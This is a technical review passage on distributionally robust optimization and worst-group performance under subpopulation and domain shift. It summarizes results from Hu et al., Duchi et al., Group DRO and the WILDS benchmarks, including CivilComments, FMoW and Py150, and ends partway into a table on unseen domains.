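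This result is less discouraging for covariate shift. If the label rule stays the same, the Bayes classifier remains the best classifier however common each input becomes, so a learner with unlimited capacity and data would gain nothing from robust training. Any benefit must come from the limits of real models and the scarcity of data, which can make doing better in one region mean doing worse in another.

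The third theorem covers that situation, at least for models that output a single number, as in regression or two-class problems. It applies to finite data and to most kinds of model, including neural networks. If adversarial training converges to a point, ordinary training with a steeper loss function could converge to the same point. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on examples that already have a high loss. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss.

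Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good. Under mild conditions, training with it still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, and it makes training more sensitive to outliers. They accept that adversarial training can work in regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Their conclusion about classification is stronger than the third theorem. A limited model trained with a steeper loss may learn a different decision boundary, and the theorem does not establish whether that boundary does better or worse on shifted data.

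### Restricting the adversary to categories

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the adversary's ability to reweight each data point separately. They instead let the adversary assign weights only to whole categories, which the user chooses. The adversary can then no longer weight mistakes differently from correct predictions within a category, and the three theorems no longer apply.

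For the Pearson divergence and a budget that is not too large, the worst-case error has a simple form. Let p_z be the share of category z and R_z its error rate. Then

worst-case error = R + √δ · √( Σ p_z (R_z − R)² )

The second term measures how unevenly the errors are spread across the categories. With the four cells as categories and δ = 0.5, the worst-case error is 13.1% for the first model and 15.2% for the second, so the first model is better. An unrestricted adversary in effect uses two categories, mistakes and correct predictions, and the formula becomes R + √(δR(1 − R)). The worst-case error is then 23.9% for the first model and 22.7% for the second, which reverses the ranking.

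Hu and colleagues tested the remedy with linear models on eight datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5. They compared ordinary training, training against the unrestricted adversary, and training against the restricted one. On the "adult" census data, with the classes as categories, the restricted method reduced the worst-case error under changes in class proportions from ordinary training's 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The unrestricted method performed almost the same as ordinary training, with a worst-case error of 30.4% and an average error of 15.4%.

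For four of the datasets, they merged the original classes into broader ones and used the original classes as subcategories. The unrestricted method now had a higher worst-case error than ordinary training on all four. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error was 60.1% for the unrestricted method, 52.1% for ordinary training and 43.0% for the restricted method. The restricted method's lower worst-case error again came with a higher average error, 34.2% against 17.5%.

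Hu and colleagues had expected the restricted method to perform best, because they scored the models using the same categories and budget it had used in training. The experiment therefore shows that the method can achieve its goal, but not how it handles shifts across categories the user did not anticipate.

Knowing the right groups may not be enough either. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They defined groups by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, and tried several forms of DRO over those groups, as well as balanced sampling and separate models for each group. With few exceptions, none of these did better than ordinary training on all the data, whether overall, in the worst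 group or in any single group. They suggest that improvement may require more data from those groups, or less noise in the prediction problem.

Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, proves that for very large models the weights may have no lasting effect at all. Consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by small gradient steps on the squared loss. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, and training arrives there whatever the weights are, as long as they settle at positive values. Zhai extends the result approximately to very wide neural networks. Regularization helps only when it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data almost perfectly. This obstacle affects weights for named groups as much as arbitrary ones.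 (Zhai uses "subpopulation shift" for any reweighting within the training support, so for Zhai the term includes general density distortion.)

### Reweighting the inputs but not the labels

Another way to restrict the adversary doesn't require categories. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) lets the adversary choose weights that depend only on the input x, not the label, which makes this a worst case over covariate shifts. When labels are partly random, the adversary can make a difficult kind of input more common, but it can't select the examples whose labels happened to give a high loss. The objective therefore depends on the loss at each input averaged over its possible labels.

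Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin. In their synthetic data, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and follow a rising line with a lot of random noise. The other 15% lie to the left and follow a falling line with no noise. Ordinary training fits the majority. Its average loss is about 0.8 on the right, where the noise makes a better fit impossible, and 1 on the left. An adversary who sees the labels mostly picks points on the right with large noise, which no line can predict. An adversary who sees only the inputs picks the left side, which the model can learn to fit better.

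Most datasets have only one label per input, so a high loss on a single example may come from a difficult input or an unlucky label. Having several annotators label the same input would help to separate the two, but nobody can observe the same patient's future more than once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss is smooth, changing by at most a constant L times the distance between two inputs. Their method can spread some of an example's loss to nearby examples, which largely removes an isolated high loss but preserves a whole region of high losses. At L = 0 the method is the same as ordinary training, and as L grows without limit it becomes the unrestricted game.

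This replies directly to Hu and colleagues, whose result Duchi and colleagues cite as a case where the unrestricted adversary gives more weight to all misclassified examples. Smoothness is the more important half of the reply. If each input has only one possible label, the expected loss at an input is the actual loss, so an adversary who reweights only inputs can still single out every mistake. Only the smoothness assumption prevents this, and it requires a measure of distance under which similar inputs are about equally difficult.

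The guarantee that Duchi and colleagues prove gets much weaker as the number of input features d grows. In the version they mostly use, the method's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(d+1)) with n training examples. With ten features, halving this bound takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data. Their simulations were more encouraging: with up to ten features, the method was clearly better than ordinary training and the unrestricted game on the worst 5% of the data with as few as 500 examples. With 50 features, it needed more than about 1,000 examples to do clearly better.

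They also tried three real problems:

- **Word similarity.** Thirteen people had rated each pair of words from 0 to 10, so the researchers could measure the expected loss directly. They trained on 1,989 single ratings. Ordinary training did little better than guessing on the worst 5% or so of the test pairs. The unrestricted game cut the error there by nearly half, and reweighting only the inputs cut it further.
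- **Wine quality.** The researchers trained on 1,500 red wines and tested on white wines. Reweighting only the inputs gave the lowest loss, both on all the white wines and on the worst subsets of them. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones.
- **Reoffending.** The COMPAS dataset records whether people convicted of a crime reoffended. The researchers split it by seven attributes, such as age, race and sex, and measured the error on the worse side of each split. With ordinary training, this error was about 38% for six attributes and 44.6% for the attribute "young". Two versions of the unrestricted game increased the error on every split, one by 1.2 to 7.4 points and the other by 4.0 to 10.9. With the better of two settings of L, reweighting only the inputs reduced it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and left the "young" split about the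 same.

The COMPAS result is the most relevant to Hu and colleagues because the task is classification and each prediction is scored as right or wrong. The unrestricted adversary did as badly as they would predict. The restricted one helped slightly, but not on the split with the highest error.

Fixing the label rule is a strong assumption here. Duchi and colleagues point out that unrecorded circumstances such as income may vary with race and affect who reoffends, so the same recorded facts could imply different risks in different groups. They extend the method by assuming a limit on how much these hidden factors can change the expected loss. The higher the limit, the closer the method comes to the unrestricted game.

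### Continuous losses and limited models

Duchi and Namkoong keep the adversary that can reweight any data point, based on its label as well as its input, and ask whether training against it helps in practice. It might, despite the theorems, for two reasons. First, a continuous loss distinguishes confident mistakes from narrow ones, and safe successes from narrow ones, so the adversary's weights carry information that a count of mistakes lacks. Second, a limited model can't fit everything, so changing the weights changes what it fits.

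Their main classification experiment used images of digits. The training set had 60,000 images, nearly all handwritten, and the researchers replaced between 0 and 10% of them with typed digits. The classifiers were linear models on top of features from a small neural network, and they had no information about which images were typed. The table gives error rates on typed digits:

| Typed digits in training | Ordinary training, all digits | Robust training, all digits | Ordinary training, digit 9 | Robust training, digit 9 |
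|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.4% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. So an adversary without group labels can help a minority group in a classification task, even when performance is measured by counting mistakes. Adding typed examples helped much more. Going from no typed digits to 1% cut the error of ordinary training by about two thirds. Robust training without typed digits barely changed that error, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

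In a second experiment, models classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, with 100 training images per breed. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. The overall gain is unexpected from a method that sacrifices average performance for the worst cases. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training acted as a form of regularization, so the result is weak evidence that robustness itself helped.

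The third experiment was a regression problem, where Hu and colleagues also expect the method to work. The task was to predict a community's violent crime rate from 122 attributes. Compared with standard regularized regression, robust training had a similar or slightly higher median error but much smaller errors on the communities that were hardest to predict.

The method depends on a suitable budget, and Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose one in general. They suggest two rules of thumb. The first is to split the training data into five parts by the value being predicted and choose the budget that gives the lowest loss on the worst part. The second is to tune the budget on a small extra dataset from a population known to be difficult. Both rules require some knowledge of groups, which the method was meant to avoid.

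### What a wide adversary costs

A wider budget needs more data, because rare examples have more influence on the result. Duchi and Namkoong study budgets in which the penalty on a large weight w grows like w^k, so a smaller k allows more extreme weights. For k of 2 or more, the gap between the learned model and the best possible one shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), as in ordinary statistics, so halving it takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much. They prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

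Faulty data are often a more immediate problem. The adversary puts more weight on examples with high loss, and a wrong label gives a good model a high loss. Suppose 3% of the training labels are wrong and the model predicts the true label for all of them. If the adversary can put all the weight on the worst 15% of examples, the mislabeled ones can receive 3 / 15 = 20% of it. The learner then gives up accuracy on other examples to fit the wrong labels.

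Zhai and colleagues show this effect on the COMPAS data. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with ordinary training and with two kinds of unrestricted DRO, one based on CVaR and the other on the Pearson divergence. Both had lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimizer was working properly.

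The researchers then removed likely outliers by training an ordinary model and deleting the 200 cases with the highest loss. They did this five times, removing 1,000 cases in all. On the remaining data, both kinds of DRO were stable and did better than ordinary training. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both kinds of DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

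The second step is more convincing because, with the flipped labels, the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the data. In the first step, a case with a high loss might be an error in the records or a correct record of an unusual person, and deleting a fifth of the data based on high loss surely removes some of both.

Their remedy, DORO, filters each batch of training examples before the adversary reweights it. It ignores the share ε of examples with the highest losses and applies the worst-case loss to the rest. The user must choose ε, which should be at least as high as the true share of faulty data. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO gives better and more stable results than plain DRO on COMPAS, photographs of faces and online comments.

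*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes two checks for any method that protects against both distribution shift and faulty data. The method should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when the training and test distributions are the same apart from the contamination, and to ordinary DRO when the data are clean. According to the paper, many existing methods have trouble meeting such conditions or lack guarantees of efficient computation.

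A filter based on loss alone can't distinguish bad data from a rare group that the model handles badly. In the four-cell example, the mistakes on A-night make up 2% of all photographs. If they also had the highest losses, a filter set to 2% would discard them all, and the measured error on cats at night would fall from 40% to zero.

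## WILDS datasets scored by group

On five of the ten WILDS datasets, a model's score depends on its performance in particular groups, not on its average performance. Of these, CivilComments is the benchmark's only pure subpopulation shift, because every group in the test data also occurs in training. The other four also test on data from later years, or from countries, users or code repositories that don't occur in training. Koh and colleagues call these four hybrids.

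### CivilComments and its sixteen groups

CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to predict which are toxic. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority decided the label. Crowdworkers also recorded whether the comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These annotations describe the comment's text, not its author.

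Earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain identities. To measure this, Koh and colleagues compute two rates for each of eight identities. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and the true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it does not flag. The model's score is the lowest of these sixteen rates, which is the same as worst-group accuracy with one group for each combination of identity and label.

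Splitting each of the eight identities by label shows which kind of error a model makes on each. A model might be right on 85% of comments about Muslims and 85% of comments about Christians, yet most of its errors could be flagging harmless comments in the first group and missing toxic ones in the second.

The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. The mixture formulas for separate groups therefore apply only loosely. For example, giving more weight to comments that mention Black people also raises the share of comments that mention both Black and White people.

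The training and test comments come from a random split of the articles, so the mix of groups is about the same in both. The shift comes entirely from scoring each group as if it were the whole test set. Of the 133,782 test comments, 3,335 are non-toxic and mention Black people. Testing on these alone gives each a weight of about 40 and every other comment a weight of zero. For the smallest group, the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, the weight is about 257.

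### How a mention becomes a sign of toxicity

Toxic comments mention some identities much more often than others. For each identity, the table shows what share of the test comments that mention it are toxic, calculated from the group sizes. It also shows accuracies that Koh and colleagues report for models trained to do equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments overall. The toxic shares in the training data are similar.

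| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The models flag more of the harmless comments about an identity when that identity appears more often in toxic comments. The order is the same in both columns except for "male" and "other religions", which are nearly tied. Accuracy on toxic comments tends to be higher for the identities that appear in them more often.

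Bayes' rule shows how this can happen without any mistake in training. Among comments that mention Black people, there are 0.46 toxic comments for every harmless one. Among those that mention Christians, there are 0.10. If the rest of a comment's wording is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, the odds of toxicity are 3 × 0.46 ≈ 1.4 for a comment that mentions Black people, a probability of 58%, and 3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.31 for one that mentions Christians, or 24%. A model that flags everything above 50% will therefore flag the comment if it mentions Black people and pass it if it mentions Christians. This maximizes accuracy on the training mix. Within the group of comments that mention Black people, however, the mention can't help separate toxic from harmless comments, because they all contain it, so it only makes the model more likely to flag them.

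The table doesn't prove that this is the whole explanation. Comments about race may be harder to judge, and crowdworkers may disagree about them more. One could check by training a model on a single group to see how accurate it can get, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, which Koh and colleagues consider too little. They accept that part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy may come from these differences in difficulty.

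### Group DRO

An obvious response to a worst-group score is to train for it. Group DRO does so by restricting the adversary of the previous section to the weights of named groups, with no limit on how far those weights can move. The objective is therefore

minimize over models the maximum over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an efficient way to train neural networks on this objective. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

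1. Measure the current model's loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the model by a small step that reduces the loss, with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on day photographs and 1.2 on night photographs, and both groups start with a weight of 0.5. With a large step size of 0.5, the multipliers are 1.11 and 1.82, and the new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the next round would raise the night weight to 0.73. As the model improves on night photographs, their weight grows more slowly, and it falls if the loss on day photographs becomes the higher of the two.

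An earlier version of the algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. The gradual update has been proven to converge for convex losses and adds less than 5% to the running time. Every training example needs a group label, but the trained model can make predictions without one.

The method has a weakness when the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the worst group's loss is too, and the weights have almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender:

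| How the network was trained | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted the training data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In the first row, both networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every training group, so their errors on the rare group came from failing to generalize to new images. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the network makes some training errors, and the group weights influence where. Ordinary training concentrates them in the rare group, while Group DRO spreads them more evenly. Zhai's proof that weights lose their effect in very large models without strong regularization relies on the same logic. Some effect can remain, though. On the Waterbirds photographs, Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst group even with a perfect fit, compared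 with 60.0% for ordinary training.

Accuracy also drops more between training and testing for small groups. In one Waterbirds model, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This makes the algorithm give small groups more weight, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

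A simpler alternative is to sample equally from every group during training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this came within about six points of Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, equal sampling scored 64.8% in the worst group, ordinary training 66.4% and Group DRO 77.7%. Equal sampling seemed to overemphasize the rarest group there and do worse on the others as a result. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always leads to the Group DRO solution, but nobody knows those weights in advance, and for neural networks they may not exist.

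### What the baselines gained on CivilComments

Koh and colleagues trained the language model DistilBERT in seven ways, with early stopping and five runs for each. Some methods treated the two classes as the groups, while others used four groups, defined by the class and whether the comment mentions Black people. CORAL and IRM, which are meant for unseen domains, penalize certain differences between domains.

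| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of the two classes | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling of four groups | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL, four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM, four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

The benchmark's main comparison is between ERM, at 56.0%, and Group DRO, at 70.0%. But sampling the two classes equally reaches 69.2% without using any information about identities. The remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between runs, since Group DRO's standard deviation was 2.0 points. So on this dataset a class weight, the most restricted kind of weight, achieved nearly the whole gain. ERM did worst on toxic comments, the rarer class. For example, it recognised only 57.4% of toxic comments that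 mention other religions.

CORAL and IRM appear to improve on ERM by about ten points. Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which samples equally from the four groups before adding either penalty. Equal sampling alone does just as well, and tuning selected the weakest available penalty for both methods.

Dividing the comments into finer groups helped little. Koh and colleagues chose mentions of Black people because accuracy on non-toxic comments was lowest for that identity, at 72.2%. But the class-balanced models did even worse on toxic comments that mention Christians, at 69.2%, and the four groups don't separate those comments from other toxic ones. Accuracy rose slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some other groups, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of the class and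 the eight identities, performed about the same as the other versions.

The score counts a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one as equally bad. A real moderation service may weigh them differently, and it could reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by moving the threshold for flagging. The score also doesn't measure performance on combinations of identities, because the dataset has too few such comments for reliable estimates.

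### Four datasets with familiar groups and new domains

In the hybrid datasets, group weights can represent changes in the shares of familiar groups, but not new years, countries, users or repositories.

| Dataset and task | Scored group | New in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW: identify the type of building or land in a satellite image | Worst of five world regions | Years from 2016 on (training ends in 2013) |
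| PovertyMap: estimate household wealth from a satellite image | Urban or rural areas, whichever is worse | Countries |
| Amazon: predict a star rating from the text of a review | The user at the 10th percentile of accuracy | Users |
| Py150: predict the next token of Python code | Names of classes and methods | Code repositories |

The next table shows how much the new domains matter. It compares ordinary training on held-out data from the training domains with its results on the new domains. (For FMoW and PovertyMap, the benchmark's official figures for performance without the shift come from a different comparison, in which the training set includes some of the new domains.)

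| Dataset | Familiar domains, all data | Familiar domains, scored group | New domains, all data | New domains, scored group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (accuracy) | 59.7% | 58.3% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Amazon (accuracy) | 74.7% | 57.3% | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Py150 (accuracy) | 74.5% | 75.4% | 69.6% | 67.9% |

On **FMoW** images from the training years, the model was 69.1% accurate for Africa, its second-best region after Oceania. On images from 2016 on, it was 32.3% accurate for Africa and between 55% and 59% accurate for the other four regions. The regional gap appears only when time shifts too. Koh and colleagues call this a compounding effect, in which a shift to new domains can widen the differences between groups.

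When the researchers replaced half of the training images with newer ones, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so the later African images are not simply impossible to classify. A shortage of African examples does not fully explain the low accuracy either, because Oceania has the fewest training images and did not have a similar drop. Koh and colleagues suspect that African infrastructure differs more from that of the data-rich regions and changed more over the period. The African images also show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from elsewhere.

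This is a problem for any method that looks for the worst group in the training data. Before 2013, Africa was among the best regions, so Group DRO over regions would probably have given it little weight. Koh and colleagues did not test this. They used years as the groups, so their Group DRO model was trained to do well on the worst training year.

**PovertyMap** covers 19,669 villages and towns in 23 African countries, each with both urban and rural places. The countries are divided in five different ways, and each time the model trains on 13 or 14 countries and is tested on four or five others. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth is measured separately for urban and rural places, and the lower of the two is the score. The shift to new countries reduces the overall correlation by 0.04 and the lower group correlation by 0.12, so here too it hurts the scored group more.

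The overall correlation of 0.78 on new countries is higher than both the rural correlation (0.46) and the urban one (0.59). This couldn't happen with accuracy, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies. Urban places are generally richer than rural ones, so a model that can tell a town from the countryside captures much of the overall variation in wealth. Because the overall correlation also depends on this difference between the groups, the lower group correlation is not a guaranteed minimum for other mixtures of urban and rural places, as worst-group accuracy would be.

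**Amazon** is only partly a subpopulation problem. The aim is to do well for all kinds of users, but the training set has reviews by 1,252 users and the test set has reviews by 1,334 others, so no test user appears in training. Accuracy for individual users ranged from 12% to 100%. Some of this spread is chance, because each user has only 75 test reviews. If every user were equally easy, the user at the 10th percentile would have an accuracy of about 65.4%, compared with the observed 53.8%. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between the 10th percentile and the average. Testing on new users lowers both the average and the 10th percentile by about three points, so it hardly widens the gap.

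**Py150** contains code from 8,421 GitHub repositories. The scored group is the tokens that name a class or a method, which are what programmers mostly want autocomplete to fill in. They make up about 12% of the tokens in both training and testing, so scoring only them gives each a weight of about 8.5. The model predicts these names slightly better than the average token in familiar repositories and slightly worse in new ones, because projects use different names but the same punctuation and keywords. As in FMoW, the model does worse on the scored group only when the domain is new, though the effect is much smaller in Py150.

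No baseline beat ordinary training on any of the four:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Py150 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

Ordinary training's lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Py150. On Amazon, its lead over Group DRO is less than one review per user, since one review out of 75 changes a user's accuracy by 1.3 points. These results are also a poor test of Group DRO's usual purpose, because the groups used in training differ from those used in scoring. FMoW was grouped by year in training but is scored by region, PovertyMap by country but scored by urban and rural area, and Py150 by repository but scored by kind of token. Group DRO might do better with matching groups, but the FMoW figures suggest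 that matching would not be enough if the model does well in training on the group that is weak in testing.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. Without attribute labels in the training data or in the validation data, which researchers use to choose among trained models, the algorithms consistently raised worst-group accuracy on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or class imbalance. They raised it little under attribute imbalance and not at all when the test attributes never appeared in the training data.

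To find out why, the researchers split each network into the layers that extract features and the final classifier, and balanced the data for one part at a time. Balancing the classifier's data gained 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but nothing under attribute imbalance, where balancing the data for the feature layers gained 1.1 points. With attributes that were missing from training, both approaches did slightly worse than ordinary training. This pattern makes sense if ordinary training learns useful features for the first two problems but combines them badly. When an attribute is rare or missing, the features themselves may be inadequate.

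The comparison included CVaR training, which lets the adversary reweight any example. Without recorded attributes, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 75.5%, barely changed it on CivilComments (62.9% against 63.2%), and lowered it on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 48.2%. So an adversary that can choose any region of the data is an unreliable substitute for known groups.

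The results on CivilComments also differed from those in WILDS. Yang and colleagues used a larger language model, BERT, and a smaller training set of 148,304 comments. Sampling the classes equally scored 61.0%, slightly below ordinary training, although a milder reweighting by class reached 68.6%. Group DRO scored 61.5% with only the classes as groups and 70.6% with the recorded identities. Whether class and group weights perform almost equally, as they did in WILDS, therefore depends on the set-up. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues chose every model's settings and stopping point by its worst-class or worst-group accuracy, which already helped ordinary training.

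That choice has a large effect in general. Across six datasets, choosing the stopping point by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 15.0 points below the best available. Choosing it by the accuracy of the worse class, which requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

A higher worst-group accuracy can come at a price elsewhere. Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, it tended to go with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that turn out to be correct, and worst-case precision takes the class where this share is lowest. The MIMICNotes dataset, on predicting deaths in hospital from clinical notes, shows what happens:

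| MIMICNotes | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 76.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 18.7% | 72.6% |
| Worst-case precision | 63.1% | 25.7% |
| AUROC | 85.3% | 85.0% |

(These figures come from the detailed results for the dataset. The paper's summary table lists 83.1% and 83.7% as the worst-group scores, which must be a different measure.)

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. It barely changed, so the model trained with Group DRO ranks patients no better than the ordinary model does. Mainly, it predicts death more often, so it catches more of the patients who die but raises many more false alarms. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold for predicting death might have had much the same effect. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how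 bad a missed death is compared with a false alarm, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

Pretraining networks on two larger and more varied collections, instead of the standard ImageNet collection, also consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images. This improvement required no group labels.

### Results from 2026

CivilComments is still in use, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends Group DRO with a term for changes that the named groups do not capture, a compromise between group weights and general reweighting. The new method reached 51.6% in the worst group and 82.8% on average, while ordinary training reached about 2% in the worst group and 89% on average. All methods in the experiment used the same text representation, so the 49-point gain in the worst group comes from a fair comparison. But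 51.6% is lower than the 56.0% that ordinary training reached in WILDS, where the whole language model was fine-tuned.

In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a model that took about a minute to train on a desktop computer had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people. Its accuracy on harmless comments that mention Muslims was 60.1%. So the bias that motivated the dataset is still easy to reproduce with a small model.

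Other methods avoid using group labels in training. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training examples by how much higher the model scores the correct class than the other one, splits them at the median, and trains the network to rely on patterns that hold in both halves. The half with the smaller score differences should contain more cases where a misleading shortcut fails. The method then refits the final layer on a small validation set with group labels and chooses the version of the network that does best after refitting, because a network that performs poorly beforehand can still contain good features. Average worst-group accuracy over several benchmarks, including CivilComments, was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best comparable method. The earlier methods' figures come from their own papers and protocols, so a difference of about three points is only moderate evidence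 of an improvement.

In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) combine several trained models instead of training a new one. They set a target for the combined model's loss on familiar data, then choose the combination whose loss rises most slowly above that target as the class shares change. They report better results than Group DRO and IRM on tests that include CivilComments. The method is designed only for changes in class shares, so it does not directly protect against a change in the identities that comments mention.

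For FMoW, the groups used in training still differ from the groups used in scoring. Like the original WILDS baselines, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses years as the training domains and regions only to calculate the scores. It also explains that in the official score, images from a sixth category, "Other", count towards overall accuracy but not towards worst-region accuracy.

Another approach is to change which data people collect. Pan and colleagues, who found that several unequal training mixtures work about as well as equal shares of every group, also calculate which examples to add next. With two classes and one two-valued attribute, three numbers describe the mixture: the share of one class and, within each class, the share of examples whose attribute matches the class. They estimate how easily the features separate the classes and the attribute values, then use that estimate to derive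 how changing each number would affect accuracy on a balanced test set. The best change often differs from moving straight toward equal shares. In their experiments, it improved accuracy more efficiently from some starting mixtures, and finding it doesn't require training many trial models.

Pan and colleagues mainly measure the average accuracy over the groups, which can hide a weaker group. In their theoretical model with equally separable classes and attribute values, if the attribute matches the class in 64.5% of the training examples, the four groups have shares of about 32%, 32%, 18% and 18%. Their formulas then give an average accuracy of 91.8%, only 0.3 points lower than with equal shares. But accuracy on the two smaller groups is 89.7%, 2.4 points lower than with equal shares. A small imbalance near the best mixture barely lowers the average because the larger groups gain almost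 as much accuracy as the smaller ones lose. Pan and colleagues report that directions calculated from worst-group accuracy led to similar choices in practice, but a mixture that is nearly optimal on average may still be a poor choice for a dataset like CivilComments, which is scored only by its worst group's accuracy.

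## WILDS datasets with unseen domains

In the other five WILDS datasets, no test domain occurs in the training data. For example, the test photographs come from new cameras, and the test tissue comes from a new hospital. Group weights are undefined for such domains, and weights for single data points also fail if the new images lie outside the training support. If all the training hospitals had pink slides and the new hospital had purple ones, no weighting of the training slides would add a purple slide.

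Predicting labels for the purple slides therefore requires assuming that something stays constant across hospitals. For example, the shape of the cell nuclei might indicate a tumour at every hospital, whatever the colour of the stain. Data from several hospitals help us choose between such assumptions. If the shape of the nuclei predicts tumours at all three training hospitals and a certain shade of pink does so at only one, it is safer to rely on the shape. But the training data can't prove that the same rule holds at a fourth hospital.

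Koh and colleagues define an unseen domain by its source, not by what its data look like, so a new domain may still overlap heavily with old ones. For example, 80% of a new camera's photographs might be of kinds that also occur in training, though in different proportions, and the other 20% might be taken in snow, which never occurs in training. If the model errs on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. Reweighting the training data can account for the 8 percentage points from the first group, but not for the 10 from the snow photographs.

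### What changes in each dataset

| Dataset and task | Training domains | Test domains | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: name the animal in a photograph from a motion-activated camera | 243 cameras | 48 cameras | Background, plants, light, camera angle, shares of species |
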